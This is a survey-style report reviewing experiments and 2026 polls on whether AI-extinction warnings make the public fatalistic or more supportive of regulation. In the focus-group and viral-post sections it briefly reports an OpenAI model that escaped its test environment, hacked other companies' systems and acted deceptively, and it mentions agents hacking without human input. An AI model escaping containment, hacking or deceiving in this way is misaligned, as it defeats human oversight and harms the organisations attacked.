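The earliest of these tests dates from December 2022, slightly before the letters. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Participants read or watched a real news item about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate more than articles did.

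In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item.

| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 points | 0.7 |
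| Fox News article | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the estimate most. It was extremely alarming, but in it he also demanded a worldwide shutdown, so readers learned what might prevent the disaster. The Observatory published the weak result for the last article even though the Observatory's director had co-written it. The Observatory suggested that items from trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content, and groups of 50 are too small to rank them reliably.

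The Observatory's other main measure exaggerates the effect. The Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of extinction before and after they saw a news item, and counted them as more aware if AI had moved up their list or newly appeared on it. It counted people who moved AI down as unaffected. Suppose the news item had no effect, but 20 people in 100 happened to move AI up and another 20 moved it down. The measure would still show raised awareness in 20% of the audience. People who name AI right after a video about AI may also only be remembering the video.

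The rise in average estimates doesn't have this flaw, but neither study had a control group. People who spend several minutes thinking about extinction might raise their estimates no matter what they read. The Observatory also did not check whether the rise lasted.

Its first study found no increase in support for military involvement in developing AI. This mildly eases the worry that frightened people will want their own country's military to win an AI race.

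The survey at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 used the same kind of design. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report results for the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, about half the audience. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

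People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. With so few people, the pattern among experts could easily be chance, but it makes sense that an argument has most effect on those who haven't heard it before.

Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who gave a high number was therefore predicting what would happen if nobody stepped in, and could still believe that a treaty would work. The survey shows that people can leave a talk with a doom-laden title both more worried and more supportive of prevention. However, these people had chosen to attend, and one of the authors was trying to persuade them of his argument.

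In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterward, 52% were at least moderately more worried about an AI catastrophe, and 56% were at least moderately more supportive of federal rules on AI. The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the change the explanation caused.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

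Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford who posted her results on an online forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful, doom-focused version described only the dangers. The hopeful version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

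| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction from AI | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read about the risks or discuss them | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

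The fearful version of the article raised both support for regulation and interest in the subject, the opposite of what would be expected if doom-focused articles made people give up. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, but chance could explain its lead. The forum's software nevertheless posted a summary beneath the results claiming that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people in each group, Johanna would probably have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.23 between two articles, so she could not establish that they were equally effective either.

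She also looked at why the articles worked. Readers who felt more fear supported regulation more, and so did those who thought regulation would be effective or found the article credible. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, which may have offset part of its advantage from frightening people. These links are correlational, as in most of the climate studies. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer to do the work. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results.

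Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran a larger experiment in May 2024, on a sample matched to the American population. Some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one of similar length on its risks, and a control group read only a short definition. On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points.

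In this experiment, alarm changed support for regulation slightly. The article on benefits made people more optimistic about AI but did not change their support for regulation.

The risks in the article were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment does not show how people react to warnings of extinction. The comparison may also be biased, because Palm and her colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but did not apply a similar test to the control group. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the group that read about risks with 877. If impatient people care less about regulation, removing them only from the group that read about risks would create part of the effect.

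### Confidence in safety testing

Partly because of that result, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included a "Doomsday" reading packet in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They found that such descriptions made little difference. They used the packet to check that reading could change anybody's mind in one session. It contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures.

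Of the 100 Americans who read the packet, 97 passed a comprehension test. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and about 37 for the second. A factor of 37 means that the answers were 37 times as probable if people had changed their minds as if they had not.

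Of the findings in the AI experiments, the loss of confidence in testing comes closest to supporting Pinker's view. Safety testing is one of the main proposed remedies, so doubting that it works is a loss of response efficacy. But people with that doubt might conclude that nothing will help, or they might want governments to ban the systems instead. Hou and colleagues did not ask which policies people favoured.

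The result may also be partly an artefact of the questions. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions described tasks that are harder to test for, confidence would have fallen after any packet. Readers of the other packets answered the same questions, so comparing the Doomsday group with them would have shown whether this happened, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The result on society is more reliable because the question did not change.

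It was unclear whether reading about catastrophe changed people's answers about losing control of AI. A modest change would have been hard to detect with 97 participants.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics of extinction stories worry less that they cause fatalism than that they distract people from present risks. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial asking people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, recounts that the journal's editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Their objection is a version of the finite pool of worry in which both threats come from the same technology.

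In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether such narratives distract people from AI's present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

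The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
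| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly missed significance after the correction. Critics would have predicted that fall, but it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Based on the reported p-values, the third experiment is evidence against a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the 1-to-10 ratings of ability, likelihood or impact. The experiments therefore provide good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least for a few minutes after reading.

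Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which would be strange if they were picturing everyone on Earth dying. Many may have used the scale to express general seriousness, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about how they weigh extinction against misinformation.

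Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI regulation in their second experiment, and offered people in the earlier experiments a petition for responsible AI development. Both measures are directly relevant to whether alarm leads to action, but the article reports results only for ability, likelihood and impact.

Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does. She says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

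Governments and foundations could still be distracted even if readers are not. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing this would mean finding out what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily distract from present harms.

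Events in late 2023 give the critics only limited support. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing harms, yet she described the order as "quite comprehensive". In August, the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million, its largest grant to the group until then. In the critics' favour, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the rest. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, but it is hard to find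 the neglect that critics predicted.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages fail to interest people at all, and that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children. Unlike some critics, they do not think the messages distract people from other harms.

In October 2025, a study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces respondents to choose, which avoids the problem of many people rating everything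 highly.

Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average, and it came last or second to last in most groups. (The abstract says that it did worst "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six.)

The word "lowest" is easy to misread because MaxDiff compares messages only with one another. The invented figures below show two scenarios in which MaxDiff would give nearly the same scores.

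| Share who would sign a petition after seeing | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 5% | 5% |
| A message about jobs | 15% | 8% |
| A message about children | 14% | 7% |
| A message about extinction | 10% | 3% |

In both worlds extinction is the weakest theme, 5 points behind jobs and 4 behind children. The extinction message doubles the number of signatures in World A and backfires in World B. Trippenbach and colleagues showed every group a message, so they cannot tell these worlds apart. Their suggestion that a movement built on catastrophic risk might be "counterproductive" goes beyond what they tested.

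The choices are also predictions, since people said which message would move them but were not asked to act, for example by signing a petition. Focus groups gave reason to doubt the prediction for the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom connected the danger to politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

Three sentences are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, the midpoint of the scale. A better sentence might also have raised the extinction theme's score, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that subject mattered more than style.

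They offer three psychological explanations for the result. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these mechanisms on messages about AI. The claim that people avoid thinking about death is hard to reconcile with their account of *The Day After*, a film they credit with mobilising the public against nuclear weapons. They explain that many viewers in 1983 remembered the Second World War, so nuclear destruction felt real. But the film did not change its viewers' policy preferences.

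Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This fits their argument that people respond to a particular victim. But few people who want a law search for information about it, so a lack of searches is poor evidence of a lack of support.

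The paper comes from staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, who take the risk of extinction seriously. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to laws on testing, audits and liability that would help prevent a catastrophe. They have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, although Seismic had already committed itself to the alternative in an earlier report.

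Whether this strategy would work depends on what people demand once they are angry. Suppose that a message about jobs gets 15 people in 100 to contact their representatives, and one about extinction gets 8. If a fifth of the first group and half of the second ask for a law that would reduce the risk of extinction, the jobs message produces 3 requests for such a law and the extinction message produces 4. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about present harms could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Nobody has yet measured how often such campaigns lead to broader laws, so popularity alone is not enough to choose between the two kinds of message.

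### Message tests in 2026

Pollsters and campaigners tested many more messages in 2026, usually for their own purposes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 videos and measures how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that attacked AI companies in populist economic terms did better than those on other subjects. One example script pairs a warning that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years with a promise of guaranteed work, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

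ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, objects that no credible research supports the 75% figure and that Blue Rose asked leading questions elsewhere in its survey. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that the videos failed to persuade, since a false claim may be very persuasive. A more serious limitation is that support for a party is weak evidence of support for an AI law. Viewers might have liked the promise of free health care and ignored the rest. Blue Rose also does not report how messages about extinction performed.

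*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents rated public figures' statements, none of which predicted extinction, without knowing who had made them. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must exercise moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear".

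Toscano and Stone also asked when companies should face major fines. About 70% favoured fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system "went rogue" and shut down a power plant. The second scenario sounds like science fiction, but it involves a specific harm and a company to blame. The similar levels of support suggest that people may be put off less by strange dangers than by vague ones, though the survey didn't test this directly.

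They then told each respondent about one policy position of a Democratic or Republican candidate, chosen at random, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Holding AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. This question at least makes people think about a vote, but Toscano and Stone rightly advise taking the answers "with a grain of salt", because respondents were considering one issue in isolation.

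The most direct test of extinction messages that year used focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction to each moment of a script. In the first script, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei supported the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

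Between the rounds, details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped a closed test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Participants, most of whom had not heard of it, stopped treating the danger as far-fetched, and many were horrified. The script now moved from present harms to the incident, then to possible catastrophes, and then to specific rules such as government testing and a "kill switch".

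In the first round, people supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Extinction messages may therefore not be needed to win support for such rules, though they may affect how urgent the rules seem. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, and a more frightening script would not resolve those doubts. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore American limits, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

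Engagious does not report the size of the groups or of the effect. Between rounds, it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The second round was also held later, so the improvement may not have come from the incident alone. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found its claims about health and growth unconvincing. But it was looking for arguments in favour of regulation, and people who believe those claims might have written a better script.

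### Why the results seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compare extinction messages with different alternatives. An extinction message can increase support for action more than no message does, but less than a message about jobs.

| Study | Compared with | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | The same people's earlier answers | Estimated chance of extinction, concern | Both rose |
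| Johanna | A control group and other articles | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause | All rose |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Ratings of catastrophe and of present harms | The first rose, with no consistent change in the second |
| Hou and colleagues | The same people's earlier answers | View of AI's effect on society, confidence in testing | Both fell |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on other themes | Which message people said would make them act | Extinction came last |
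| Engagious | An earlier script | Reactions in focus groups | More convincing with a real incident |

Johanna found that alarming articles raise support for regulation, which is the relevant result for a newspaper deciding whether to run a story about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that other subjects appeal to people more. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more useful to a campaign with money for only one advertisement.

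Length probably matters as well. In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues told some people in a single sentence that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in that group and 58% among people who saw no such message. Johanna's and Palm's participants read whole articles, which have room to explain how a disaster might happen. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages, and brevity may weaken a claim as strange as human extinction more than it weakens a claim about losing one's job.

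The dates of the experiments also differ. In the Observatory's surveys, 6.9% of participants named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%, and only the first sample included Dutch people. Even so, people who first heard the argument in 2022 were in a different position from people who had known it for three years. The Harvard survey suggests that people new to the argument change their views most, so the same article might have less effect in 2026. A real incident could have the opposite effect by making a familiar argument believable.

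None of these studies asked people directly whether they thought an AI catastrophe was inevitable, so they test whether the messages cause fatalism only by measuring its likely effects, such as lower support for regulation or less interest in the subject. They also don't show that alarm makes AI a priority. In a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An article that persuaded another tenth of the public of the danger could leave the share who name AI as a top issue almost unchanged.

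## The surge of AI extinction coverage and its political effects in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning over the danger from AI. His warning of human extinction spread across the United States, and no researcher controlled who saw it. The midterm elections followed eight weeks later. Polls and votes from those weeks might show whether such warnings make people fatalistic or lead them to demand action.

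This is a rough test of how doom-focused coverage affects public support for action. The story was so widely covered that pollsters had no comparable group of Americans who had missed it, and other bad news about AI came out around the same time. A poll taken only after the event can't show that opinion changed, so the most useful polls repeat a question that the same pollster had asked before 8 September.

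### The post and the response

Coxon wrote in a post late on a Tuesday evening that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

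Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied, "Jacob is correct here", in a post quoted in Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon had described the threat, and Hubinger gave readers a reason to doubt the remedy, since his team might be expected to have the plan. Witte's model predicts that a message combining high threat with low efficacy will make many people avoid the subject.

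There was little sign of avoidance in the first two days. PBS News Hour led its programme with the story the next evening and reported that the post had more than 70 million views. By 10 September it had passed 150 million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several, and many viewers were outside the United States. The number of American voters who read the post was certainly much smaller.

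Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) pointed out that others had given the same warning and received far less attention. One possible reason is that Hubinger agreed with a departing colleague while still working at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described his reply as making the warning "vastly more explosive". Another possible reason is that Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before they would have vested, and that he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This is a good reason to doubt that he was advertising, but it doesn't answer Serazio's argument that even a sincere warning can help to sell AI.

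Recent incidents may have helped too. Participants in focus groups that Engagious ran that summer found the danger less far-fetched after hearing about an AI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other companies. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) linked its report to a story about AI agents hacking systems without human input. A single viral post isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

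Much of the coverage concerned the odds of a catastrophe. Axios reported that millions of people had just learned that AI researchers routinely put them at 10%, 20% or more. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's warning failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do about the risk. She called it another doomsday post that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". She acknowledged that her description of the public was an impression from her daily work.

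Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an essay on pacing AI development, but President Trump dismissed the warnings. Americans therefore heard people inside the industry warn of the danger while their president told them not to worry.

### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

Politico and the polling firm Public First surveyed Americans from 13 to 15 September. Landymore (2026) covered the result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but according to the article's own summary, most people believed AI could destroy humanity. A person can believe that without being terrified. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also presented a poll result as fear. In The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk".

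Later that month, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is tempting to set this beside earlier polls:

| Pollster and date | Question, in short | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
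| Jain, May to June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The difference between the Jain and Quinnipiac results does not show that alarm almost tripled over the summer, because the questions and samples differed. Jain asked registered voters whether extinction was *likely*, while Quinnipiac asked all adults about something that *could potentially* happen. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

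The pollsters also recruited respondents differently. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares only five surveys, all of which chose people at random, and leaves out the many online polls that anyone can volunteer for. As a reason, it cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. YouGov relies on volunteers, so its percentages deserve some caution. Its trends are more trustworthy, because much the same bias should affect every wave.

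In all five of Roser's surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. These results show that American opinion leaned negative in 2026, but not whether the events of September changed it.

### What the repeated questions show

A few pollsters asked the same question more than once:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
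| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Only Quinnipiac clearly polled both before and after Coxon's post, and its polls show no increase. It interviewed 1,397 people in March. If the September sample was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2, and weighting would widen it somewhat. That rules out a large increase, but not a small one. If the story reached half the country and persuaded 3% of those people that AI would do more harm than good, the national share holding that view would rise by only 1.5 points, which these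 polls could easily miss.

Quinnipiac's question is also about everyday life. Someone newly convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2030 may still expect it to be useful at work until then, so opinion about extinction could have changed a lot while this figure stayed the same.

Pew's longer series stops in June, so it serves only as a baseline, but it includes an earlier surge. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. (Roser notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021.) The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the first big wave of extinction warnings, and an annual survey can't separate their effects.

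YouGov's question about the end of the human race can separate them a little better, because YouGov asked it twice in 2023. In April, before the one-sentence statement on extinction, 46% were concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, after six months of wide coverage of that statement, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%. Concern may have risen briefly in the summer and fallen back, but YouGov detected no lasting increase after the most prominent extinction warning up to that time. The figures don't suggest mass despair either, since people in despair would be unlikely to say they were unconcerned.

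YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and fell 1 point among conservatives. Because the comparison spans three years, much or all of the increase among liberals could have come before Coxon resigned. It is also harder to attribute the increase to extinction coverage alone, since conservatives were exposed to the same headlines.

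Pew surveyed 5,273 people about AI from 12 to 18 October, following up on earlier polling. Park (2026), *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that respondents were more worried than before that AI was moving too fast. It also highlights sharp rises, driven by young adults, in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. It would be odd for these two concerns to stand out if extinction coverage was the main cause. Frightening coverage might still have made people more negative about AI in general, including its effects in classrooms, but reports about power use and cheating are a simpler explanation.

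YouGov polled Britons in the week of the warnings and published the results as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. That timing makes the poll better evidence of an effect of the coverage than an annual survey would be. But the hacking incidents were also in the news and may also have raised concern, and a poll from one week cannot show how long the worry lasted.

#### Naming AI without a prompt

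All these questions mention AI, and several mention the end of humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory asked an open question about possible causes of extinction, without mentioning AI. In April 2023, only 12.3% of its American sample named AI, while 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The Observatory's sample was small, but the gap is so wide that many of YouGov's concerned respondents had probably not been thinking about the danger until YouGov asked.

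The same must be true of some of Quinnipiac's 73%. A viral post might remind people of a worry they would already have admitted to if asked, which would raise the unprompted figure a lot but barely move the prompted one. Agenda-setting research would predict this effect on salience, and repeating the Observatory's question before and after a surge of coverage would be a good way to detect it.

### Other reasons to distrust AI

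Public opinion of AI had been getting worse for months before September. Gallup (2026) found in a May survey that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become more negative after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. In the same survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected it to add jobs, Semafor reports. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) already said AI was advancing too quickly.

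Some of the autumn poll headlines are less informative than they look. In a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In February, 63% had told Pew that it was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The two questions differ, so the similar results don't prove that opinion stayed the same. But the October figure can't be evidence that Coxon's post turned the public against the pace of AI, because most people already thought it was too fast in February.

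The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped, while 63% thought it hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

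Data centres gave people a more local grievance. Annenberg found that 49% opposed building new ones in their area and 21% supported it. A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found more support, with 37% in favour and 28% against, but support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's electricity bills and to 12% if it would add $50. The 14-point drop at $5 suggests that opinion about AI can change quickly when people know what it would cost them.

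Cyberattacks are harder to separate from extinction, because the same stories often covered both. Coxon warned of systems that could "hack anything", and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. When it asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that a majority were concerned about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Coxon mainly feared loss of human control, and Quinnipiac's result suggests that this was not most people's main fear, even at the height of the coverage.

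### Support for rules, and doubts about the government

Quinnipiac's September results give little sign of the fatalism about remedies that critics expect doom-focused coverage to cause. In the poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

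Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 86% favoured safety standards, at least 59% must have held both views. That is at least four in five of those who were concerned. At least 13% of Americans supported the standards without being concerned about human survival, so alarm about extinction can't be the only source of support for regulation. The Engagious focus groups had suggested the same.

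These answers were easy to give. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned a downside, slower development, but anyone who already thought AI was moving too fast would have seen that as a benefit. A fatalist might also support a law, thinking it can't hurt. So the figures are good evidence that worried people had not turned against regulation, but much weaker evidence that they expected it to succeed.

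Americans were pessimistic on that point well before September. In the spring, majorities in every age group and education level doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Most Republicans and Democrats distrust different institutions, but few people in any group trusted AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3% had a lot.

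A person who wants strict rules, doubts that the government will make them work and distrusts the companies has little reason to expect a good outcome. This pessimism resembles the low confidence in government that Hart and Feldman produced with a news story about unresponsive politicians. Extinction coverage isn't needed to explain it, because disappointment with Congress is much older than Coxon's post. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan may have made it worse, but finding out would require measurements of confidence from before and after the admission.

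### Party differences

Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) emphasised that worries about AI crossed party lines, but whether they did depends on the question asked.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | – | 49% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May to June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
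| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI, employed people only (Annenberg, February to March) | 50% | 41% | 32% |

Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to think AI was moving too fast, but far less likely to call its risks very serious. The September figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pollsters asked the other three questions before the surge, so the 24-point gap might reflect the timing as well as the wording.

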